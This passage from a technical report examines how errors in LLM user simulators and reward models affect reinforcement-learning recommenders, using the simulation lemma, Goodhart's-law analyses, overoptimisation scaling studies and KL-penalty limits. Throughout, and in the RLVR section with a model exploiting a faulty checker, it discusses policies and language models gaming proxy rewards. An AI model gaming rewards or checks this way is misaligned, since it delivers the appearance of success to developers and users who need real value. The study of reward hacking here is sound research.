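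Two quantities measure the simulator's error. Let ε_R be the largest difference between simulated and real reward for any state and action. Let ε_P be the largest L1 distance between the simulated and real probabilities of the next state, which is the sum of the absolute differences over all possible next states. If a real user has a 5 per cent chance of leaving after a screen and the simulated user never leaves, the probabilities of leaving and staying are each off by 0.05, so ε_P is at least 0.1. Rewards lie between 0 and R_max.

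For a fixed policy, let V(s) be the real return from state s and V̂(s) the simulated one. Each is the immediate reward plus the discounted return from the next state s′:

V(s) = r + γ Σ P(s′) V(s′)

V̂(s) = r̂ + γ Σ P̂(s′) V̂(s′)

Subtracting one from the other gives three terms:

V̂(s) − V(s) = (r̂ − r) + γ Σ P̂(s′) [V̂(s′) − V(s′)] + γ Σ [P̂(s′) − P(s′)] V(s′)

The reward term, r̂ − r, is at most ε_R. The middle term carries forward the gap from later states. If D is the largest gap in any state, this term is at most γD. The last term is the cost of predicting the wrong next state. All real returns lie between 0 and R_max/(1 − γ), so moving probability from one state to another can change the expected return by no more than ε_P/2 times that range. Together,

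D ≤ ε_R + γD + γ ε_P R_max / (2(1 − γ)).

Moving γD to the left and dividing by 1 − γ gives the form of the lemma in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026):

D ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_P R_max / (2(1 − γ)²)

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.9, the reward error is 0.05 and the transition error is 0.1, then the reward term is 0.5 and the transition term is 4.5. The simulated return could therefore be wrong by up to 5.0, where the maximum possible return is 10.

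The squared term makes transition errors matter much more over long sessions, a point that *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also makes. With the same two errors and a discount factor of 0.5, the bound is 0.2 out of a possible 2. At 0.95, it is 20 out of a possible 20, so it guarantees nothing about the long-term planning that developers use reinforcement learning for.

The bound is a worst case. With the same errors as before, suppose the simulated user gives a reward of 1 on every screen and never leaves, while the real one gives 0.95 and has a 5 per cent chance of leaving after each screen. At a discount factor of 0.9, the simulated return is 10 and the real one is 6.6, so the gap is 3.4, compared with a bound of 5.0. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) proves a tighter bound and shows that the original is loosest when errors or discount factors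 are large.

Choosing between policies can double the effect of the simulator's error. The simulator might score its top-ranked policy D too high and the truly best policy D too low, so the chosen policy could be up to 2D worse than the best one.

### Accurate on the old feed, wrong on the new one

The lemma uses the largest error across all states and actions, but developers usually measure the average error on logged data, which covers only the situations that the old policy created.

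The survey of model-based reinforcement learning gives a second version of the lemma that allows for this. Its bound has one term for the model's error on the logged data and another for how much the new policy differs from the one that collected the data. A simulator can therefore have a very small error on the logged data and still be useless for judging a feed very different from the one users saw when the data was collected.

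If 1 in 100 logged screens showed only pranks, a simulator that predicted reactions to the other 99 perfectly but greatly overrated the pranks would be 99 per cent accurate on the logs. A policy trained in that simulator would learn to show only pranks, and the simulator would then be wrong about every screen. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) make the same argument in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* about a model that fails on a single transition, which a policy can learn to visit repeatedly.

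They propose fitting the simulator to a different target:

minimise, over simulators M̂, the maximum over policies π of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|

where M is the real world. One player searches for the policy whose return the simulator gets most wrong, and the other adjusts the simulator to reduce that error. Dann and colleagues prove that the search for the worst policy is itself a reinforcement learning problem, with the simulator's one-step error as the reward. Ordinary training does something similar by accident, because overestimates raise the simulated reward.

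Under this target, a simulator can leave out anything that does not affect the return. Dann and colleagues give the example of a television showing static in the background. A model without the static predicts the scene badly but still gives every policy the correct value. Similarly, an LLM user simulator does not need to write human-sounding comments, as long as its clicks and exits are right.

This is hard to apply to recommenders because someone has to measure the real return of the worst policies. Dann and colleagues tested their method on control tasks, where trying out a bad policy does little harm. A platform would have to show its customers feeds chosen because the simulator predicts them badly.

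Role-playing simulators differ slightly, since nobody fitted them to the old policy's logs. But developers who check them usually do so against logs, so the check covers the old feed and not the new one.

### Why real-user value rises and then falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of why a policy often improves for a while before it gets worse, which the simulation lemma does not explain. The paper considers only errors in the reward and assumes the transitions are correct.

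The explanation uses the *occupancy measure* of a policy, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less:

η(s, a) = Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), summed over all steps t

A policy's return is then the sum of η(s, a) × R(s, a) over all states and actions. If we think of each occupancy measure as a point in space, the possible points form a solid with flat faces. Each corner is a policy that always takes the same action in a given state. A reward function is a direction in this space, and training moves the policy in that direction until it can go no further.

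Karwowski and colleagues measure the angle between the true reward and the proxy (here, the simulated reward), after removing any part of either that no policy can affect. At 0 degrees, the two rewards rank all policies identically. Below 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction from a point inside the solid also raises the true reward. When the path reaches a face of the solid, it can only continue along the face. It follows a direction that still raises the proxy, but the true reward may fall in that direction.

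A feed with three kinds of clip can show this. The real user gets 6 points from a pottery clip, 4 from a prank and 0 from a news clip. The simulator has the same values for pottery and news, but 8 for pranks. The angle between the real and simulated rewards is about 33 degrees. Training starts from an equal mix of the three kinds and always moves in the direction that raises the simulated reward fastest.

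| Stage | Pottery | Pranks | News | Simulated reward | Real-user value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| News reaches zero | 43% | 57% | 0% | 7.1 | 4.9 |
| End | 0% | 100% | 0% | 8.0 | 4.0 |

At first the policy replaces news with pottery and pranks, which also benefits the real user. Once no news is left, it can raise the simulated reward only by replacing pottery with pranks, which the real user likes less. The simulator's error is the same throughout, but it starts to do harm when the policy runs out of changes that both raise the simulated reward and benefit the real user.

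Karwowski and colleagues use this picture to derive a rule for when to stop training. The developer first chooses θ, the largest angle that might separate the proxy from the true reward. During training, the developer tracks how much proxy reward the policy gains per unit of distance it moves through the space. Each turn at a face lowers this rate. Training stops when the rate falls below sin θ times its value when no face is in the way, which equals the length of the proxy's direction vector.

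In the feed example, the rate after the turn is 24 per cent of the initial rate. With θ at 33 degrees, sin θ is 0.54, which is more than 0.24, so the rule stops training at the turn, where the real user gets 4.9 points. The rule would have stopped in the same place even if the simulator had been right about pranks, and the user would then have missed out on 0.9 points. The developer could justify continuing only if they were sure that θ was below about 14 degrees.

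The researchers tested their account in thousands of small artificial worlds, such as grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. They built proxies by blending the true reward with an unrelated one in varying proportions. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. Stopping early prevented the fall every time, but lost 10 to 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. The 19.3 per cent figure depends on how the researchers generated the worlds and proxies, so it should not be used as an estimate for recommenders.

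To apply the rule to a simulator, a developer would have to know θ, and estimating it takes evidence about real users. If the true angle is larger than the value of θ the developer uses, the rule offers no protection. The rule also does not cover transition errors. If simulated users stay when real ones would leave, the same policy has a different occupancy measure in the simulator than in reality, so the solid has the wrong shape.

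### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Wealth has a heavy tail, while height has a light one, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average person.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models a measure M as the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ that is independent of G. It then examines how G changes when only the options with the highest M are kept and the selection becomes stricter.

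If both G and ξ are normally distributed, G keeps improving, as it did in the selection example, while the correlation between M and G among the remaining options shrinks very slowly towards zero. If G cannot exceed 1 and ξ has an exponential distribution, G eventually stops improving, but further selection does no harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this weak Goodhart. If G cannot exceed 1 and ξ follows a power law, which has a heavy tail, G rises, then falls, and ends up no better than with no selection, which they call strong Goodhart. When errors have a heavy tail, an enormous score nearly always comes from an enormous error, so the winner's real value is about that of an option picked at random.

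A heavy tail in the goal can have the opposite effect. If the goal and the error both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the highest-scoring options are exceptional on the goal itself, and selection works very well.

For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective one can safely be, given the correlation between the measure and the goal. Few developers would worry about a simulator whose scores had a correlation of 0.9 with real ratings, but at that level the limit is about the top half. At 0.99, it is the top 14 per cent, and safely taking the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

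They also simulate a recommender whose designers misjudge how easily it changes its users. Each item is a number, and the user's lasting preference θ is 0.2. What the user wants at round t is a mixture of this preference and everything they have seen so far:

θₜ = (aθ + x₁ + … + xₜ) / (a + t)

where xₜ is the item shown in round t. The smaller a is, the more the user's wants follow the feed. After each item, the user says whether they would like a higher or a lower number, and the algorithm moves by ω/t in that direction. Satisfaction over 100 rounds is the sum of 1/(0.00001 + (θₜ − xₜ)²), so it is highest when items match the user's current wants closely.

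The designers choose ω by testing on a model user with a = 50, but the real user has a = 5. They are right about the user's lasting preference and underestimate only how much the feed will change what the user wants. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 values of ω and found a correlation of 0.8 between the measure and the goal. The value that did best on the model user, ω = 0.19, scored 61,099 there but only 986 with the real user, for whom ω = 0.31 would have scored 56,539.

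The loss of more than 98 per cent is due in large part to the satisfaction formula. An exact match in a single round earns 100,000, while missing by 0.1 earns about 100, so one or two near-perfect rounds can decide the total. Real satisfaction is unlikely to be that sensitive, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that the example is not compelling evidence about practice. However, the example does show that a transition error can produce heavy-tailed discrepancies even when the designers know the user's tastes exactly.

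The simulator's errors may also depend on the goal, real-user value, so the effect of optimisation doesn't depend on tails alone. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that goal and error are independent. It finds that selection still improves the goal when both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error. But it also constructs a case in which large errors tend to fall on options of low value. In that case, stronger selection drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. A simulator that overrates clickbait in particular would have errors of this kind.

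### Evidence from language models

The closest experimental test of these ideas comes from chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the chatbot is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model stands in for people much as a user simulator does.

Gao and colleagues studied what happens when a chatbot is optimised too strongly against such a model. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised answers against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

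They tried two ways of optimising. One was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other was reinforcement learning. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. They measured how far each method had moved from the starting policy π₀ by the *KL divergence*,

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) log(π(x) / π₀(x)),

which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy makes rare choices common. Picking the best of 1,000 answers corresponds to a KL divergence of about 5.9. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

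best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how quickly the answers improve at first, and β reflects how strongly the proxy's errors lower the score. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and further optimisation makes the answers worse.

Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, gave better gold scores and less overoptimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned hardly anything. The size of the chatbot mattered less than one might expect, since a chatbot with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

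Independent normal errors can't explain these curves, because with such errors the gold score would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy will keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. A recommender that moves away from the feeds in the logs could have the same problem.

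Later work found the same shape elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that learn from human comparisons without a separate reward model, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted those as well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best achievable gain depends on the amount of data. It grows roughly as

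√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. They confirmed the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The mathematics is that of the selection example, in which someone picks the highest of many normal draws from noisy evidence.

If K is not the limit, doubling the gain means multiplying log M by four, so a developer who started with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion. More data also justifies a larger K, but only in proportion to log M. Collecting more human judgements therefore makes a proxy safer to optimise, but very slowly.

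These experiments involve single answers rather than sessions, and they use models in place of humans. They are good evidence that overoptimisation follows a regular curve, but we can't use them to predict where the curve would peak for a recommender trained on an LLM user simulator, which may never have learned from the platform's users.

### What a KL penalty can and cannot prevent

If errors do most harm far from the starting policy, an obvious remedy is to penalise the policy for moving away from it. A *KL penalty*, which GRPO usually includes, subtracts β × KL(π‖π₀) from the reward, where β now sets the strength of the penalty.

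Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and the penalty did not improve the score at a given distance. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the KL penalty can fail completely when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. A policy can then achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy, while being no more useful. It behaves normally nearly all the time and very occasionally does something whose proxy reward is far too high.

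In the table's example, the policy shows items scoring above a threshold t with probability 1/t, which raises the average score by at least 1, and otherwise behaves like the starting policy. In the light-tailed case, scores under the starting policy are standard normal. In the heavy-tailed case, the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. The last column uses the *chi-squared divergence*, Σ π(x)²/π₀(x) − 1, which penalises making rare choices common much more heavily.

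| Threshold t | KL cost, light tail | KL cost, heavy tail | Chi-squared cost, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.37 | 10 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.08 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.013 | 1,000 |

If the tail is light, the KL penalty for exploiting extreme scores quickly becomes too large, but if the tail is heavy, the penalty shrinks as the exploited scores become more extreme.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of real value, and real value has no upper limit, loosening the penalty lets the policy achieve as much real value as one likes. They tested two open reward models, partly by scoring tens of thousands of random or model-written texts, and found the scores consistent with light tails. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores and found none that a policy could have exploited without incurring a large penalty.

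But Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of an option's real value. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on real value. They describe a proxy that is exact for very good and very bad options but erratic for middling ones. Its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of real value, yet strong selection on the proxy nearly always picks middling options.

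The theorem shows that harmful policies with a low KL penalty exist, not that training will find them. A reward with an upper limit rules out the extreme case. SUBER's ratings stop at 9, so its policy cannot gain from one recommendation in a million that scores a million. Designs such as RecoWorld would reward total watch time or clicks over a session, which have no natural limit. Capping them would help, although Kwa and colleagues point out that a capped reward can fail to match what the designer wants. A limit also does not prevent ordinary exploitation. In the selection example, no error was larger than 10, but the winner was still usually a bad choice.

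Several later proposals replace the KL divergence with a stricter measure. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a penalty based on the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL as a limiting case, keeps the reward finite when tails are heavy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends a chi-squared penalty on occupancy measures instead of on individual choices. The difference could be large for a recommender, because showing slightly more pranks on each screen barely changes any single choice, but after twenty screens it may leave the user in a state of boredom that the old policy never produced.

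Laidlaw and colleagues count a proxy as reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under the starting policy. They prove that the proxy reward minus their penalty gives a lower limit on the improvement in true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) reports that the required strength of Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty is proportional to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation. A proxy with a correlation of 0.9 therefore still needs 44 per cent of the penalty required for a proxy with almost no correlation. The paper also extends the idea by training against the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation.

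All such penalties depend on the starting policy being worth staying close to. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which concerns language models trained on automatic checks of their answers, notes that a KL penalty limits how far a policy moves but not in which direction. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a case in a similar setting where training was already reducing the model's exploitation of a faulty checker. Strengthening the KL penalty cut accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 per cent because it kept the model close to its earlier, worse behaviour. A penalty could likewise keep a recommender close to a starting policy that fills the feed with clickbait.

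*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies very capable systems that pursue a fixed objective defined only by outcomes. It gives conditions under which the result is provably catastrophic unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Under those conditions, random behaviour is safe, and limiting the system's capability by the right amount produces good outcomes. The paper's setting is much broader than a video feed, and a recommender can only choose from its catalogue, but the result again favours limited optimisation over the maximum.

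### The missing measurements

To apply any of this to an LLM user simulator, a developer would have to measure how large its errors are, how heavy their tail is and whether they fall mainly on bad recommendations. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical studies of tails in real applications. Kwa and colleagues measured the tail of the reward models' scores, but not of the models' errors.

Most comparisons of simulated users with real people reveal typical errors, but rare ones are much harder to find. If a simulator badly overrates 1 item in 500, a test on 200 randomly chosen items will miss the problem about two times in three. A test on ten items, the number of pairs in SUBER's human study, will miss it 98 per cent of the time. A developer would need to check about 1,500 items with real users to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one such error. A policy that trains for a million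 steps in the same simulator has many more chances to encounter one.

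## Comparisons of simulated users with real people

Researchers can work out in theory which simulator errors would do harm, but they have to measure which errors simulators actually make. The most direct way is to give people and simulated users the same task on the same system and compare what they do. The broadest such comparison comes from customer service, not recommendation.

### Customers played by people and by language models

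*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 451 people with 31 language models in the role of a customer. It uses τ-bench, a set of 165 airline and retail tasks for testing AI customer-service agents. Each task has written instructions for the customer, whom a language model normally plays. Together, the people covered every task three times. In the main experiments, the agent was always GPT-5.2.

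In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, replied in full sentences, volunteered that it did not remember the order number, and thanked the agent at the end. The person took eight turns, compared with three for GPT-4o.

The same differences appeared across the whole study. People used three words or fewer in 29.0 per cent of their messages, compared with 1.0 per cent for GPT-4o. Polite phrases appeared in 15.3 per cent of people's messages and 49.0 per cent of GPT-4o's. Simulated customers tended to give their details early, and when something went wrong they often suggested another approach where a person might write "This is ridiculous". These differences made the agent's job easier. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with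 people but did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8 per cent with the most favourable ones.

Zhou and colleagues combine their measurements into a *User-Sim Index* from 0 to 100. For each habit, such as politeness, they compare the simulator's rate M with people's rate H:

score = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

On politeness, GPT-4o scores about 48. Averaging such scores gives four behavioural components: D1 for style, D2 for how much information the customer gives and how early, D3 for questions and expressions of doubt, and D4 for reactions to trouble. A fifth component uses the mean absolute error (MAE) between the simulator's ratings of the agent and people's ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sixth uses the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which groups the tasks into five levels of difficulty and averages the gap in the agent's success rate:

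ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |p_sim(b) − p_people(b)|

where n_b of the N tasks are at level b. The index is the plain average:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100(1 − MAE) + 100(1 − ECE)) / 6

Separate groups of people, compared with one another, score 92.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scores 76.0.

For training a recommender, some of these components matter much more than others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an ECE of 0.081, the same as between groups of people, but it came 28th of 31 on the index because it wrote and reacted so differently from people. The formula for habits also doesn't distinguish between doing something too rarely and doing it too often. A simulator that complains half as often as people gets the same score, 67, as one that complains twice as often, although only the first would make bad service look acceptable.

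On the ratings, the component closest to a simulated reward, people scored 97.4 and no simulator scored above 78.3. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55 per cent of the scale and its overall performance by 18 per cent, but it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

More capable models were not reliably better simulators. Newer GPT models tended to score higher than older ones, but Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro 61.7. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the small GPT-4o-mini at 72.1. The study predates today's strongest models, but its results give no reason to assume that those models imitate people better. Four models that other researchers had fine-tuned to imitate users or people did no better, with scores between 46.9 and 67.2.

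Better prompting was not a simple fix either. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 per cent, closer to the 11 per cent for people. But expressions of doubt rose from 7 to 13 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for people, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

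The human data in the comparison also has weaknesses. The participants lived in the United States and were acting out a written role, so they had no real purifier to return. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifiable User Simulation for Search and Recommendation Systems* that when a person and a model play the same role, they can differ because of how the person interpreted it. A language model also screened the human sessions for quality. If it rejected careless or impatient customers more often, the real gap is larger than the study measured.

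τ-bench checks success automatically by comparing the final database with the expected one. The people playing the customer rated 70.6 per cent of the sessions that failed this check as successful, and 33 per cent of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some customers may have missed the agent's mistakes, but a fixed answer key does not directly measure value to real users either. This is relevant to systems such as SimRec, which reward a policy for reaching a known correct answer.

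### Differences between groups of users

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked whether simulated customers represent some people better than others. They used 18 retail tasks from τ-bench and recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups. GPT-4o was both the agent and the simulated customer.

The agent succeeded in 50.6 per cent of tasks with white Americans who speak Standard American English, and in 39.4 per cent with Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1 and 33.4 per cent. The difference between the two dialect groups remained after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

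The success rate with simulated customers was 50 per cent by design, because the researchers had picked three tasks at each of six levels from 0 to 100 per cent. Real speakers of Standard American English had almost exactly the same average, but their success rates were higher than the simulated ones at some difficulty levels and lower at others. The typical gap at a given level was 11.7 percentage points for this group and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer who tuned the agent on these simulated customers would have no sign that it served one group much worse.

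Seshadri and colleagues' conclusion that simulation underestimates the agent on the hardest tasks and overestimates it on moderate ones needs some caution. American participants succeeded in 30.8 per cent of the tasks at which simulated customers had always failed, and in only 39.0 per cent of those with a simulated success rate of 60 per cent. But the tasks were sorted by just five simulated runs each. Chance probably contributed when a task failed all five, so new simulated runs of those tasks would also succeed more than 0 per cent of the time.

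The same agent's success rate also depended on the simulator. Across all 115 retail tasks, it was 67.0 per cent when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 per cent when Sonnet 4.5 did.

### From service desks to shop windows

In both studies, customers have a definite task and must explain it in conversation, whereas someone scrolling through a video feed explains nothing and may not know what they want. The success rates therefore do not transfer to video feeds, and early disclosure matters only for recommenders that hold a conversation or take instructions, as RecoWorld's would. Inflated ratings, missing frustration and sameness between users are more likely to carry over, because they seem to come from the language models rather than the task. Chen and colleagues' comparison with Kuaishou records found similar faults. Differences between groups may also carry over, but these studies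 cannot show that people's dialects or backgrounds would affect simulated clicks in the same way.

Shopping records give more direct evidence. For *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior* (2026), Tang, Mi and colleagues collected 5,274 browsing sessions from a large East Asian marketplace and had simulators browse the same kind of pages. The simulators included RecAgent and Agent4Rec, which role-play using text input, and Customer-R1, which was trained step by step on real behaviour. The team's own system, RecVerse, takes screenshots as input and was rewarded in training for whole sessions that resembled real ones. The hit rate measures how often a simulator picked the same items as the real shopper.

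| | Steps per session | Click rate | Add-to-cart rate | Purchase rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real shoppers | 13.5 | 9.1% | 15.9% | 13.5% | – |
| RecAgent | 7.4 | 18.1% | 80.1% | 64.3% | 8.1% |
| Agent4Rec | 14.4 | 23.4% | 55.1% | 31.0% | 17.0% |
| Customer-R1 | 19.9 | 5.5% | 5.9% | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| RecVerse | 16.3 | 7.8% | 20.0% | 4.9% | 10.5% |

Agent4Rec has the highest hit rate largely because it acts on so many items. Its sessions are about the right length, but it buys more than twice as often as real shoppers, so matching one statistic doesn't guarantee matching others. Simulators trained on real behaviour buy too rarely, and even RecVerse buys only about a third as often as real shoppers. Putting more weight on choosing the right kinds of product raised RecVerse's hit rate from 5.1 to 10.5 per cent, but also increased its error in session length from 0.3 to 2.8 steps.

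### A browsing trait that changes what users like

Kim and colleagues reported that simulated users' browsing traits also affect their tastes, and this is one cause of such eagerness. In Agent4Rec and a similar simulator, SimUSER, the browsing trait is called activity and should affect only how long the user browses.

Kim and colleagues took users with low activity, switched the trait to high and left their tastes alone. Each user saw 20 films or CDs on five pages, with the best matches first. In the easier condition half the items were good matches, and in the harder one only a tenth were. These are Agent4Rec's results for films, with GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model:

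| Share of good matches | Activity | Pages viewed | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Low | 1.00 | 3.18 |
| Half | High | 3.10 | 7.44 |
| A tenth | Low | 1.00 | 3.06 |
| A tenth | High | 3.89 | 6.51 |

Simulated active users with a bad list reported twice the satisfaction of inactive users with a good one. The items they chose were also further from their stated tastes, which is consistent with the model selecting poor films to prolong browsing. In real MovieLens data, by contrast, people who rate more films give lower ratings on average (a rank correlation of −0.37). This correlation compares different people, and heavy viewers may have run out of films they expect to love, so it is only indirect evidence of how one person would change. The jump from 3.18 to 7.44 does not have this limitation, because the tastes and the recommendation list were the same in both cases.

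The proposed fix, PQA, gives the simulator a standard for judging each page. It finds a user's five favourite categories, counts how many of them each item in a past browsing session belongs to, and averages over the session. It then averages over sessions, giving recent ones more weight:

μ = Σ wᵢ × overlapᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to 0.9ⁱ

where i = 0 is the latest session. If μ is 1.5 and a new page averages 1.2, the ratio is 0.8. For films, a ratio between 0.7 and 1.0 earns the label "normal", with "above" and "below" on either side. The prompt includes the label, and two "below" pages in a row force the user to leave, however active they are.

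PQA reduced overbrowsing and the inflation of satisfaction. Kim and colleagues also trained a recommender on the simulated choices and scored it on held-out real ones. For low-activity Agent4Rec users, PQA raised the film recommender's NDCG from 0.282 to 0.305. For high-activity users, where the problem was worst, NDCG rose only from 0.2945 to 0.2950, although SimUSER gained more in that setting (0.284 to 0.302). PQA also scored higher for human-likeness, but GPT-4o, rather than people, judged this. Nobody has yet checked PQA's rule for leaving against when real viewers leave.

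### What each kind of error does to training

Uniform optimism is the mildest error because it mostly cancels out, but it becomes serious when the simulator gives every item the same top answer. Yoon, He and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Generative User Simulators for Conversational Recommendation*, asked 100 simulated people per film whether they had liked it. For 200 well-known films, text-davinci-003 answered yes every time. With such a simulator, all the rewards in a GRPO group would be equal and the policy would learn nothing. The correlation between GPT-4's answers and real average ratings was 0.24, and it rose to 0.75 when the prompt made some of the simulated users picky. These models are old, but the result suggests that an overly positive simulator can still contain usable knowledge about which films are better.

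Training on simulated users who vary too little leads to a policy that serves a narrow audience. Yoon and colleagues compared the films that simulated and real users chose to mention. Real users' choices on Reddit had an entropy (a measure of how evenly they spread) of 11.73 bits, equivalent to picking evenly from about 3,400 films. For GPT-4 users defined only by a title and surname, it was 4.78 bits, or about 27 films. When the simulation started from films that a real person had mentioned, entropy rose to 9.50 bits, or about 720 films. If simulated users all want the same few films, a policy gets little reward for learning anyone's unusual tastes.

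When simulated users rarely get annoyed or leave, a policy trained on them is penalized too little for risky recommendations. Suppose real viewers rate every clip on a steady feed 6, while on a riskier feed they rate half the clips 10 and half 1. The steady feed is better, averaging 6 against 5.5. But if the simulator never gives a rating below 5, the riskier feed averages 7.5 in simulation and scores higher. Shim, Song and colleagues, in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, warn of a similar danger for agents trained only on cooperative users. They build simulated users who are impatient, go off topic, send incomplete messages or ask for things the agent cannot do.

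*AutoSim* (2026), a study of conversational search, shows that this kind of error can occur mainly where a system is failing. On an easier set of searches, queries from an ordinary simulator retrieved results about as good as those from real users' queries. On a harder set, the quality of the results scored 0.02 for real users' queries, 0.15 for the ordinary simulator's, and 0.03 for those of a simulator fine-tuned to resemble real users. An error that appears mainly when people struggle narrows the measured gap between a bad system and a good one, so it does not cancel out when the two are compared.

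Bias tied to an item's features is worse still, because a policy can raise its reward by choosing items with the features the simulator favours. Yoon and colleagues found a possible case when they gave simulated users two recommendations, one a real reply to the user's request and the other a reply to somebody else's. Text-davinci-003 chose the relevant one 81 per cent of the time when given only the film titles, but 66 per cent when also given the explanations people had written. Persuasive text seems to have made irrelevant films more attractive. GPT-4 was barely affected, at 91 and 90 per cent, so the weakness varies between models.

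Language models also remember facts about famous items that an ordinary user would not know. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) warns that they may simulate a "superuser", and *A Literature Review on Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) calls the result "cognitive supermen". A real viewer judges an unfamiliar film by its title and poster, while a simulated one may already know the plot and the reviews. If this knowledge makes the simulator more favourable to famous films, the policy will recommend too many of them. However, GPT-4's simulated opinions correlated less with real ratings for the well-known films (0.24) than for the lesser-known ones (0.53).

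A related fault in some tests of conversational recommenders is that the prompt names the item the simulated user is supposed to want, and the simulated user then drops hints about it. Zhu, Huang and Sang (2024), in *How Reliable is Your Simulator?*, identified data leakage that inflates the measured performance of such recommenders. A policy trained with such a simulated user could learn to collect hints, which would not help it serve people who do not know what they are looking for.

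### Why resemblance is not enough

A simulator can match the average and spread of real users' ratings and still train a policy to recommend items those users like less. Suppose real users rate pottery clips 8 and prank clips 4, and the feed where those ratings were collected showed equal numbers of each. A simulator that rated pottery 4 and pranks 8 would produce the same average and spread, but a policy trained on it would fill the feed with pranks.

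Passing as human is not a reliable test either. In Tang and colleagues' study, annotators preferred the real session to RecVerse's in 74 per cent of comparisons, and to that of the strongest earlier screenshot-based system in 98 per cent. RecVerse was more realistic, but its purchase rate was still far too low. Results also depend on the judge. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) trained language models to tell real shopping conversations from simulated ones. When the only simulators in the training data were prompted ones, the detector gave a fine-tuned simulator an average score of 0.96 for being human. The score fell to 0.00 when the training data included the fine-tuned simulator.

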